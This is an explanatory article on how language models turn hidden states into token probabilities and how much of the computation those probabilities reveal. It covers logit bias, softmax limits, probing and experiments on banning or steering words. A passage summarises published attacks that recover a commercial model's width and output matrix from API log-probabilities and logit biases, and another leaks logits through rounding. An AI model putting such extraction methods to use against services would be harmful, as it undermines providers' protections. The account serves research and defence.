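# Whether token probabilities reflect a language model's underlying computation

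## How a model turns internal states into token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants write by repeating this step. Each step involves a long calculation on vectors, which are lists of hundreds of numbers in small models and thousands or tens of thousands in large ones. The model outputs only the probabilities, and commercial services often return just the largest few. Engineers alter these probabilities to keep a word out of a model's text. Researchers use them to judge how sure the model is of an answer, or search them for traces of something the model computed but did not put into words. Whether these interpretations are correct depends on how much of the inner calculation the probabilities reflect, and "reflect" can mean more than one thing.

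### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. The same word can also be a different token when it has a space in front. According to an OpenAI help page, "time" is number 2435 and " time" is number 640.

The model looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, and from there on keeps one vector at every token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there:

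new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. Information that one layer adds stays until another layer removes it, so the stream can hold information that a later layer uses but that has little to do with the next word. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one layer and one position.

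In attention, each position computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including its own. Better matches get larger weights, and the output is a weighted average of another set of vectors, the values. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use the example "refund order please". The last position puts weights of about 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25 on the three words, so it takes in most from "order". Because no position has access to later ones, only the last has access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model predicts the next token from there.

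In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) describes a model with 61 layers, layer inputs of 7,168 numbers per position and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Unlike the simple model above, it has four parallel residual streams, which it mixes from layer to layer and merges into one vector of ordinary size to form each layer's input. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ablate and Rescue* that most methods for studying hidden states are designed for a single stream and do not transfer directly to such designs.

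### From a hidden state to probabilities

The remaining steps can be done by hand for a toy model with invented numbers. Its input is "Once upon a", its hidden states have only two coordinates, and the next token can only be "time", "midnight" or "hill". At the last position, the embedding is (0.5, 0.5). The first layer adds (1, −0.5) and the second adds (0.5, 1), so the last hidden state is (2, 1).

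The model then applies a final normalisation, which usually rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. If the learned numbers are such that a hidden state of (2, 1) comes out unchanged, a hidden state of (4, 2) also comes out as (2, 1).

The unembedding is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its row and the normalised hidden state, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. For example, if the normalised hidden state is (2, 1) and the row for "time" is (1, 0), the logit of "time" is 1×2 + 0×1 = 2. If "midnight" has the row (0, 1) and "hill" has the row (0, 0), their logits are 0×2 + 1×1 = 1 and 0. The rows stay fixed after training, but the hidden state changes with the text, so the same token can score high in one context and low in another.

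Each logit is a sum because the hidden state is a sum. The logit of 2 for "time" is made up of 0.5 from the embedding, 1 from the first layer and 0.5 from the second. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) gives the same split for real models, with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed. The split shows how much each part adds but does little to explain the logit, because what the second layer adds depends on what the first layer added to the stream.

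Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so for a token i with logit zᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, their sum is 11.107, and the probabilities are 0.665 for "time", 0.245 for "midnight" and 0.090 for "hill". Because all three probabilities share a denominator, "time" becomes less probable if the logit of "hill" rises, even if its own logit stays the same. The odds between two tokens depend only on their own logits, since pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). "Midnight" is therefore e, or about 2.72, times as likely as "hill", whatever the logit of "time" is.

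### Temperature, sampling and the next step

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and "time" rises to 0.867. At T = 2 they become 1, 0.5 and 0, and "time" falls to 0.506. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but the ranking of the tokens never changes.

A decoder then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, which here is "time". A sampling decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 gives "time", one from 0.665 to 0.910 gives "midnight", and anything higher gives "hill", so a draw of 0.7 would produce "Once upon a midnight". Many systems trim the list of tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p =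 0.9, the toy model would drop "hill" because "time" and "midnight" already add up to 0.910.

In this account, the only random step is drawing a token from the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the calculation up to that point gives the same result every time if the tokens, weights and numerical conditions are the same. One pass produced one vector, and all three probabilities came from that vector. The probability of 0.665 for "time" therefore does not mean that the network tried several lines of thought and settled on "time" in two thirds of them. Results can vary slightly on commercial servers, which process requests in batches, because the exact arithmetic can depend on which other requests share the batch. When two tokens nearly tie, a tiny shift in a logit can change which one ranks first.

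The decoder adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a complete sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. According to OpenAI's *Completions*, the reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, outside users can see probabilities for at most the five most probable tokens at each position, plus the token that the decoder chose. The interface gives these probabilities as natural logarithms, so the value for "time" would be −0.41.

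### What a logit bias or a ban changes

A logit bias is a number the system adds, at a user's request, to one token's logit just before sampling. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 and expects −100 to ban the token. The table shows both on the toy model, with the two temperatures from above for comparison.

| Setting | "time" | "midnight" | "hill" | Odds of "midnight" to "hill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
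| Unaltered | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.72 |
| Bias of −1 on "time" | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 2.72 |
| Ban on "time" | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.72 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 7.39 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.65 |

A bias of b multiplies a token's odds against all the others together by exp(b). For b = −1 the factor is 0.37, and the odds of "time" drop from 1.99 to 0.73. Because the factor is exponential, even small biases can have large effects. OpenAI's help page describes trying to get the word "microwave" into recipes. A bias of 1 often failed, 5 worked, and 10 made the word appear too often. Those biases multiply the odds by about 2.7, 148 and 22,000.

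A bias of −100 lowers the probability of "time" to below 10⁻⁴³, so it will practically never be sampled. The probabilities of the other two tokens rise in proportion to their original values. Dividing 0.245 and 0.090 by their sum gives 0.731 and 0.269. The odds between them stay at 2.72, whereas a different temperature would alter those odds. The rise of "midnight" from 0.245 to 0.731 therefore reveals no new preference.

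The hidden state is (2, 1) in every row of the table. The model adds the bias after its layers have run, so the bias cannot affect their computation at that step.

Banning a token can also change what the model computes at later steps. OpenAI's help page gives a real example in which both tokens for "time" were banned and the prompt "Once upon a" led to "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Edgar Allan Poe's poem *The Raven*. The ban explains the missing "time", and the rest of the line follows from a context that now contained "midnight". Once the decoder has written "midnight", the model computes a vector for it, and every later position can attend to it. Hidden states at earlier positions stay the same because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, but every later hidden state may differ, and nothing in the text marks "midnight" as forced.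 Hydari and Iqbal describe the same effect in a customer-service program, where a few different tokens turn an order lookup into a transfer to a human. An experiment that bans a word and then compares whole answers therefore measures both the small adjustment at the banned step and the substitute word's effects on the rest of the answer.

### Three senses of "reflect"

The claim that token probabilities reflect a model's computation may mean that one can recover information about the computation from them, that some internal variable causally affects them, or that they indicate the model's confidence. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

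To test recoverability, a researcher tries to predict an internal property from the probabilities or logits and checks the predictions on new cases. This works perfectly in the toy model, where the log odds against "hill" are 2 and 1, the two coordinates of the normalised hidden state. With real models, the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states or logits. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the standard evidence, from Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had found from a network's internal vectors. They found that the probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the network's behaviour depended on that information.

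To test causal influence, a researcher changes an internal variable while keeping the text the same, then measures how the token probabilities change. Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state during generation. Activation patching replaces an internal value, called an activation, with the corresponding value from a run on a different text. An intervention should change only the intended factor, as far as possible, a requirement that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) takes from earlier work. When a model gives too few right answers to count, researchers can measure the shift in the whole output distribution, as Peng and colleagues did when they patched a small model that passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

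In the toy model, adding (0, 1) to the normalised hidden state gives (2, 2), the logits 2, 2 and 0, and a probability of 0.468 for "midnight". A logit bias of +1 on "midnight" gives the same three probabilities but leaves the hidden state at (2, 1). Someone who saw only the output could not tell which change had been made. The outputs match because the vector was added after the last layer. A vector added at an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers, which can turn it into a change in every logit.

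To test whether probabilities express confidence, a researcher compares them with how often the model is right. If the two agree, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, call this agreement "calibration". They distinguish confidence, a belief that an answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of a prediction. The toy model has uncertainty in their sense, but "Once upon a" has no correct continuation, so the probability of 0.665 can't express confidence. Even when a question has a correct answer, a model may split its probability between different ways of writing it, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10". The model can then look unsure of the answer when only the wording is undecided.

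## What the output layer keeps and what it discards

The output layer (the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax) turns a single vector, the last hidden state at the last position, into a probability for every token. The full list of probabilities usually determines the normalised vector exactly, so the output layer discards little. Most of the loss happens before this layer, which receives only that vector, and after it, when a service returns only a few probabilities or one token.

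### From probabilities back to the hidden state

In the toy model, the log odds of "time" and "midnight" against "hill" equal the two coordinates of the normalised hidden state, (2, 1). This is because the row for "hill" is (0, 0), so its logit is always 0, and the logit for each of the other two tokens is one of the coordinates.

Real unembeddings have less convenient rows, but the reasoning is the same. The logits are z = Wh, where h is the normalised hidden state and W is the unembedding. Each token gives one linear equation in the unknown coordinates of h. DeepSeek-V4 has about 128,000 equations for 7,168 unknowns, far more than are needed to solve for h.

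Someone who knows W can solve these equations under two conditions. First, every change in h must change at least one logit, which means that W has full column rank. Second, no change in h may shift all logits by the same amount, because softmax preserves only the differences between them. Without "hill", the toy model would fail the second condition, because the probabilities of "time" and "midnight" would depend only on the difference between the two coordinates, which is 1 for both (2, 1) and (−1, −2).

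Even when both conditions hold, the solution gives the normalised state but not its length before normalisation. That length still matters inside the model. Some neurons adjust the spread of the distribution by changing a coordinate that W ignores, which changes the length that the normalisation divides by.

### The softmax bottleneck

Because there are many more logits than coordinates, the logits can't vary independently. Suppose the toy vocabulary gains a fourth token, "dreary", with the row (1, 1). Its logit is always the sum of the logits of "time" and "midnight", and so for every hidden state:

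p("time") × p("midnight") = p("dreary") × p("hill")

This model cannot give "time" and "midnight" a probability of 0.4 each. The product of those probabilities would be 0.16, while the other two tokens would share the remaining 0.2, so the product of their probabilities would be at most 0.01.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes the general limit that the size of a model's hidden state places on its output probabilities. The paper considers a table A of a language's true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. A model whose hidden state has d coordinates can only produce tables of logits with rank d or less, and converting logits to log-probabilities changes the rank by at most 1. If d is smaller than rank(A) −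 1, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

Nobody knows the rank of A, because nobody has the true probabilities of a language. Yang and colleagues guessed that it is high, since the next word depends so finely on context. After "north", for example, "korea" is likely in an article on international politics but unlikely in a textbook on American history. At the time, hidden states had a few hundred coordinates and vocabularies had up to about 100,000 tokens. The researchers replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which removes the rank limit. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell to 47.7 on a standard test set, from 51.1 for the best earlier model. The improvement fits their guess but doesn't prove it, because averaging could also help by letting the model choose between topics before it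 chooses a word. Most transformers still use a single softmax, according to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026).

More recent results suggest that the limit matters little for the most probable tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that it does not restrict which token can rank first. Two coordinates are enough in principle, because if the rows of W lie around a circle, a hidden state that points towards one row ranks that row's token first. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random unembedding can produce accurate probabilities for the top m tokens when m is fairly large, and supports the proof with experiments on random and trained matrices.

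*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that, with a large vocabulary, a model can divide its probability equally among k tokens, whichever ones they are, only if k is at most half the number of coordinates. The four-token toy model has two coordinates, so it can put any single token first but can't produce every tie between two. Its rows are the corners of a square. Tokens at neighbouring corners can share nearly all the probability, but "time" and "midnight" cannot because they are at opposite corners. With 7,168 coordinates, the limit is 3,584 tokens. A trained matrix may do worse than the best possible one, but lists of five or twenty tokens are far below this limit.

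### Measuring the width of production models

The rank limit also lets outsiders measure a model's width, the number of coordinates in its hidden state. If someone collects the full logits for many different prompts in a table, with one row per prompt, each new row is at first independent of the earlier ones. Once the number of independent rows reaches the width, every further row is a weighted sum of earlier rows.

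In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove that the rank of a table of a model's logits over many prompts never exceeds the model's width. The rank equals the width if both the unembedding and the collected hidden states have full rank. In tests on open models, they measured 2,047 for Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, and 8,192 for LLaMA 65B, which matches its width. They measured 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

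Commercial services returned only the highest log-probabilities, but they also let users add logit biases, and combining the two features was enough to reconstruct the full logits. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models and also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. For ada and babbage, they recovered the entire unembedding matrix W for less than 20 dollars, up to a linear change of coordinates. This ambiguity is unavoidable because doubling one coordinate of every hidden state and halving the matching column of W leaves all the logits the same. An outsider can therefore reconstruct hidden states only in an unknown coordinate system. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make it harder.

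### The constant that softmax removes

Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Softmax removes any constant added to every logit, and this constant can vary from text to text, as *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) points out. Adding a vector v to every row of the unembedding adds the dot product of v and the hidden state h to every logit. With v = (1, 1), the toy rows become (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), and the logits for h = (2, 1) become 5, 4 and 3. The altered model gives the same probabilities as the original for every text. An outsider with only the probabilities cannot compute the constant, though someone with the weights can do so by recovering h.

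Researchers disagree about whether the constant means anything. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, use it to look for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. They compare the logit of the token just chosen with the logarithm of the softmax denominator at the next step. They interpret both numbers as measures of the same text's probability under the model, so they expect the two to agree. They take a much smaller second number as a sign of a hallucination.

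*What does a language model model?*, an essay written in response, rejects this interpretation because training penalises a model only for the probability it gives the next token, so nothing forces its logits to measure the probability of the text so far. In the toy model, if the decoder chooses "time", with a logit of 2, and the next step again has logits of 2, 1 and 0, the logarithm of the next denominator is 2.41. Adding 10 to all the logits at that step raises this logarithm to 12.41 without changing any probability.

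The essay also suggests why the comparison might work anyway. On familiar text, training raises the logit of the right token and lowers the others, which makes the denominator large. On unfamiliar text, training has had little effect, and the logits may stay small. As a by-product of training, the size of the logits would then track how familiar a text is. This is a conjecture, and the essay does not settle whether it has an exact mathematical form.

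In exact arithmetic, an outsider cannot recover the constant that the probabilities hide, even by adding biases to the logits. Chen and Gong found that rounding can make this possible, though their finding doesn't settle what the constant means. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between the numbers they can represent widen as the numbers grow. Adding the same bias can therefore round differently for a large logit than for a small one, and the rounding can determine which token scores highest. Chen and Gong recovered original logits from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using only the chosen tokens, for all 128 test inputs in each of three programs for running language models. Their proof assumes that the logits are the same each time and that the program always picks the highest score. In controlled tests, subtracting the largest logit before adding biases stopped the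 leak.

### Short lists, single tokens and earlier states

Users rarely get the full list of probabilities. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's *Completions* interface returns only the top five and that many other services return twenty. Twenty log-probabilities give at most twenty equations for the 7,168 unknowns in DeepSeek-V4's hidden state. Knowing that all other tokens are less probable rules out some hidden states, but a vast number still fit. Fedzechkina and colleagues could still use the top logits to identify some features of an image that the prompt had not asked about.

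Top-k decoding discards more, because the decoder keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, as Noarov, Mallick and colleagues describe in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding for Language Models*. In the three-token toy model with k = 2, "time" gets 0.731 and "midnight" 0.269. From these values, a reader can work out that the logit of "time" is 1 higher than that of "midnight", but not that "hill" had a probability of 0.090.

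A sampled token carries even less information. One choice from 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, and a token from the three-token toy model conveys 1.2 bits on average. Someone who repeats the same prompt can estimate the probabilities from how often each token comes up. In 1,000 draws from the toy model, "time" would come up 665 times, give or take 15. A token with a probability of one in a million would probably not come up at all.

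Even the full list of probabilities is computed from only the last hidden state. If the toy model's first layer had added nothing and its second layer had added (1.5, 0.5), the last hidden state and all three probabilities would have been the same, so the list doesn't show what each layer added. The list may also give no usable sign of information stored at earlier positions. For example, a model might store a character's name at the position where it appeared and copy it forward only when it is needed to predict the next token.

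### What longer continuations reveal

A researcher can find out about such a name by extending the text and examining the probabilities at later steps. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) organises these later outputs in an extended logit matrix. Each row is a history, the text so far. Each column combines a future, some text added to the history, with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit to remove the common constant. For example, the entry in the row "Once upon a" and the column for "midnight" followed by "dreary" is the logit of "dreary" after "Once upon a midnight", minus the average. A row with every possible future would contain everything about the history that can affect the model's later text.

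Each future produces its own set of last hidden states, so the ordinary softmax bottleneck applies to each future separately and doesn't force the whole matrix to have low rank. Golowich and colleagues found that a low-rank matrix still approximates it well. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with only the 50 most likely tokens for each future, and measured how quickly the importance of successive independent directions falls. For the open model OLMo-7b, the importance of the i-th direction was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536).

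If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of directions is enough to reach a given accuracy however large the matrix becomes, but if it is below 0.5, the number needed grows with the matrix. OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374 before training, so the pattern comes from training rather than the network's design. The full matrix is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues infer its behaviour from the consistent pattern across samples of different sizes.

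Low rank means that a weighted sum of other rows can approximate one prompt's row. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate a response to a prompt without giving the model that prompt during generation. They combined the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They measured the error by total KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For OLMo-1b, the divergence from the model's real predictions was 4.95, compared with 14.41 for a variant based on single-token logits. Outputs after many continuations therefore reveal far more about how a model will continue a text than the next token's probabilities do. They don't identify the model's hidden states, because two networks with different layers but identical outputs have the same extended logit matrix.

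### Whether the probabilities identify the whole text

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2026, first released in 2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that the function from texts to last hidden states is almost always injective. For any two different texts, they treat the distance between the last hidden states as a function of the model's weights. Because the network consists of very smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the distance is not zero. Weights drawn at random have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set, and ordinary training steps don't move them into it.

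The proof assumes that weights and hidden states are exact real numbers, activation functions are smooth, initial weights come from a continuous distribution, and training takes a finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It fails if two tokens have identical embeddings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities under the same assumptions. Softmax can give identical outputs for different vectors, but the probability that two texts produce such vectors is zero.

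Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts in several models, about five billion pairs for each, and found no two alike. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, compared with their match threshold of 0.000001. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no matches when the test rounded internal values to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits. For very long texts, limited precision makes matches inevitable. A hidden state with 7,168 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^114,688 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more texts of 6,800 tokens than that, so at least two must share a state.

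Even when only one text could have produced a hidden state, finding that text can be hard. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the computation the search requires. Nikolaou and colleagues' method for reconstructing texts needs the hidden states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. The guarantee of a single answer also covers only real texts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the parts of a transformer are not injective for arbitrary vectors.

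With the weights, exact probabilities and unlimited computing time, someone could in principle find the one text that produces those probabilities, run the model on it again and read every hidden state, including how the layers divided the work. The same method would show whether the text has an even number of letters, even if no part of the model computes this. Every property of the text can be recovered this way, so recoverability is a very weak standard. Probing sets a higher standard, because a simple classifier must be able to read the property directly, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property either.

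## Banning and biasing words

A developer can keep a word out of a model's output by telling the model to avoid it, by steering hidden states away from it, or by banning its tokens. An instruction is part of the prompt, so every layer processes it. Steering changes a hidden state partway through the network, and a ban changes only the final logits. Experiments comparing several methods on the same task show how the choice of method affects the rest of the output.

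### A game of Taboo under four conditions

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess but can't use the forbidden words on the card, which are usually the most obvious clues. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 cards from an Italian edition to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each description could have up to 30 words, and the decoder always chose the most probable token.

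In the unconstrained condition, the prompt contained the target word but not the forbidden words. In the instructed condition, the prompt also listed the forbidden words and included an instruction to avoid them and any word with the same root.

The third condition was a ban, in two versions. The fixed ban removed every token that began with the root of a forbidden word or matched the start of that root. It removed an average of 469 of Gemma's 262,145 tokens per card. The backtracking ban let the model write freely while a program checked each finished word. If the word shared a root with a forbidden one, the program deleted it, blocked its first token at that position and let the model continue from there.

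The fourth condition, which the researchers tried only on Gemma, was steering with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Many of these directions, known as features, match recognisable concepts. The researchers ran Gemma on the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by each forbidden word, and picked the feature that responded most strongly to that word. While Gemma wrote its description, they changed the hidden state h after layer 29 of 34 at every step:

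h′ = h + α‖h‖d

Here d is the average direction of the chosen features, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The push was away from the forbidden concepts, and the prompt did not mention the forbidden words.

To measure how informative the descriptions were, the researchers gave each one to a judge model. A description passed if the target word's first token was among the judge's ten most probable next tokens. This test is generous because different words can share a first token. The target's first token did not rank first for any of Gemma's descriptions. The table shows the results for the descriptions Gemma wrote.

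| Condition | Followed the rules | Used a forbidden word exactly | Passed with Gemma as judge | Passed with gpt-oss-20b as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Instructed | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Fixed ban | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking ban | 96.4% | 0% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steered | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

A description broke the rules if it contained a forbidden word, a related form or the target word. The near-perfect results for the bans mostly confirm that the software worked, since Gemma could not produce a forbidden word. Its few failures came from using the target word, which the bans did not cover.

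This happened far more often with gpt-oss-20b. With its reasoning (the text it writes before answering) switched off, the model used the target word in 12.9% of unconstrained descriptions and in 17.5% under either ban. An increase is expected, because when some tokens are banned, the softmax raises the probability of every remaining token, including the answer. With an instruction, the rate was only 3.1%. Reasoning raised the model's compliance with instructions from 72.2% to 97.4%.

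Both judges guessed the answer more easily from Gemma's banned descriptions than from its instructed ones. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a ban forces the model into less obvious but more precise paraphrases, whereas an instruction makes it overcautious and vague. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the banned descriptions did better than the instructed ones with Gemma as judge but worse with gpt-oss-20b as judge. Many of these banned descriptions contained the answer, which may have inflated the result with Gemma as judge.

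### Whether steering spares the description

With Gemma as judge, descriptions written under steering were easier to guess than those written under a ban. Candussio and colleagues conclude that banning words makes descriptions worse, and that steering avoids this because it leaves the model's associations between concepts intact.

A simpler explanation is that steering often failed to keep the forbidden words out. Of the steered descriptions, 31.4% contained a forbidden word exactly as printed and another 11.9% contained only a related form. Forbidden words are good clues, and both judges gave their highest scores to the unconstrained descriptions, which used these words most.

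A rough calculation suggests that forbidden words could explain how easy the steered descriptions were to guess. Descriptions broke the rules 1.5% of the time under the fixed ban, 44.3% with steering and 66.0% without constraints, so steering was about two thirds of the way from the fixed ban to no constraint. If guessability rose linearly with rule-breaking, steered descriptions would score about 22.3% with Gemma as judge and 8.8% with gpt-oss-20b. They actually scored 21.1% and 5.7%, both below these estimates. A direct test would compare only the descriptions that followed the rules, but the paper does not give those scores.

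People also did best with descriptions written under word bans, guessing 38.1% of the targets, compared with 31.0% from steered descriptions and 23.4% from instructed ones. These percentages match 24 of 63, 9 of 29 and 15 of 64 guesses, so two more correct guesses would have brought steering about level with the bans. The banned and instructed groups also included descriptions by gpt-oss-20b, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. People guessed 85% of the targets from descriptions that other people had written carefully.

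In the human study, steering also made descriptions more likely to switch into another language, usually English, French or Spanish. This happened in 44.8% of the steered descriptions, compared with 6.3% of those written under a ban. Some steered descriptions were fluent but wrong, such as one of *semolino* (semolina) that described a small, hard bump on the skin. Gemma made a similar error under a ban, describing the same word as a salty drop of liquid.

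The experiment tested only one way of steering, and its design may explain part of the weak compliance. Averaging the directions for several forbidden words weakens the push against each one, and the five layers after layer 29 can still raise a forbidden word's logit. Candussio and colleagues also point out that a feature can represent a concept clearly but have little effect on what the model writes. The results therefore don't show that interventions on hidden states generally preserve meaning better than bans do.

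### An instruction puts the word into the context

To tell a model not to mention something, a prompt has to identify it. In psychology, the "white bear" effect is the finding that trying not to think about something can make it more prominent in a person's mind. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They wrote 136 short prompts covering 17 concepts and made five versions of each. For the white bear, one prompt was "Describe an arctic environment." The other versions added one of these instructions:

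- "Include white bear in the description."
- "Do not mention white bear."
- "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions."
- "Do not mention flowers."

For each concept and layer, a probe was trained to distinguish sentences that evoke the concept from similar sentences that don't. The probe's score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the concept is easier to detect. The table shows average scores at the positions of the words associated with the concept.

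| Layer | Concept absent | Told not to mention it | Told to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.816 | 0.883 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a forbidden concept stays recoverable from hidden states even when the model avoids it in its answer. The first row of the table suggests that much of this is because the probe detects the concept's word in the prompt. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any attention, so the vector for "bear" is the same whether the prompt asks for a bear or forbids one, and the probe can only be detecting the word. The scores for these two kinds of prompt are identical at this layer, and there is already a large gap between them and the scores for prompts without the concept.

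The last token of the prompt is more informative, because information about the bear can reach it only through attention. The largest difference at this token was at layer 3, where the score was 0.667 for forbidden concepts and 0.389 for absent ones. The difference shrank in deeper layers, whereas prompts that asked for the concept kept high scores through the middle and later layers. The later layers therefore seem to process a forbidden concept differently from a requested one.

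The concept's position in the prompt also confounds the early peak. At layer 3, prompts that asked for the concept scored only 0.366, lower than prompts without it. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" has three more words after it. If early attention mostly collects information from nearby words, this difference could produce the peak.

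The prompts that describe the bear without naming it control for the word itself. Averaged over layers and all token positions, Llama's scores were 0.138 with the concept absent, 0.553 with it forbidden by description and 0.772 with it requested. Scores for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B followed the same order. The probes were therefore detecting more than the animal's name. However, the description "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still puts the concept in the prompt, so this control cannot show that the act of avoiding a concept keeps it active.

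On average, the forbidden words received slightly less attention when the prompt forbade the concept than when it asked for it. Ramnauth and Scassellati had also expected a prohibition to increase attention to these words. Forbidding the concept did not differ reliably from forbidding something unrelated (p = 0.55), though this comparison had only seven pairs. Some attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer, did put more weight on the forbidden words. The strongest head in the comparison with unrelated prohibitions had p = 0.0057, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so about six would reach that level by chance.

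The answers give little evidence that the forbidden concept influenced the text. Their average similarity in meaning to the concept was 0.275 when the prompt did not mention it and 0.284 when the prompt forbade it. But forbidding something unrelated raised the average to 0.299, so an increase of this size can occur without the concept being in the prompt.

The reported 0% rate of forbidden words after a prohibition may also be too low, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that named the forbidden concept and kept 375 of 408. If all 33 missing answers were excluded for that reason, the instruction failed 8% of the time, close to the 10% of answers that named the concept when the prompt didn't mention it.

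Ramnauth and Scassellati say that their evidence is correlational. They did not consistently find the strong form of the white bear effect, in which a forbidden concept would be easier to detect than a requested one. The study shows that models represent what their prompts describe, including concepts the models are told to avoid, but it does not establish that these representations help the model avoid the concept or affect its answer.

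### What changes when the model is not told

This confound does not arise if the prompt does not mention the ban. The ban leaves the hidden state unchanged at the step where it first changes which token is chosen, so the forbidden concept can be decoded there exactly as well as it could without the ban.

At later steps, the substitute word is the only trace of the ban, and the model may or may not notice that something is odd about it. The model may keep approaching the same banned word, and the program diverts it each time. An instruction can take effect before the model approaches the word. A model told to avoid "bread" when describing a baker can plan a sentence about ovens and early mornings, whereas a model under an unannounced ban may begin "a person who makes" and then need another way to finish.

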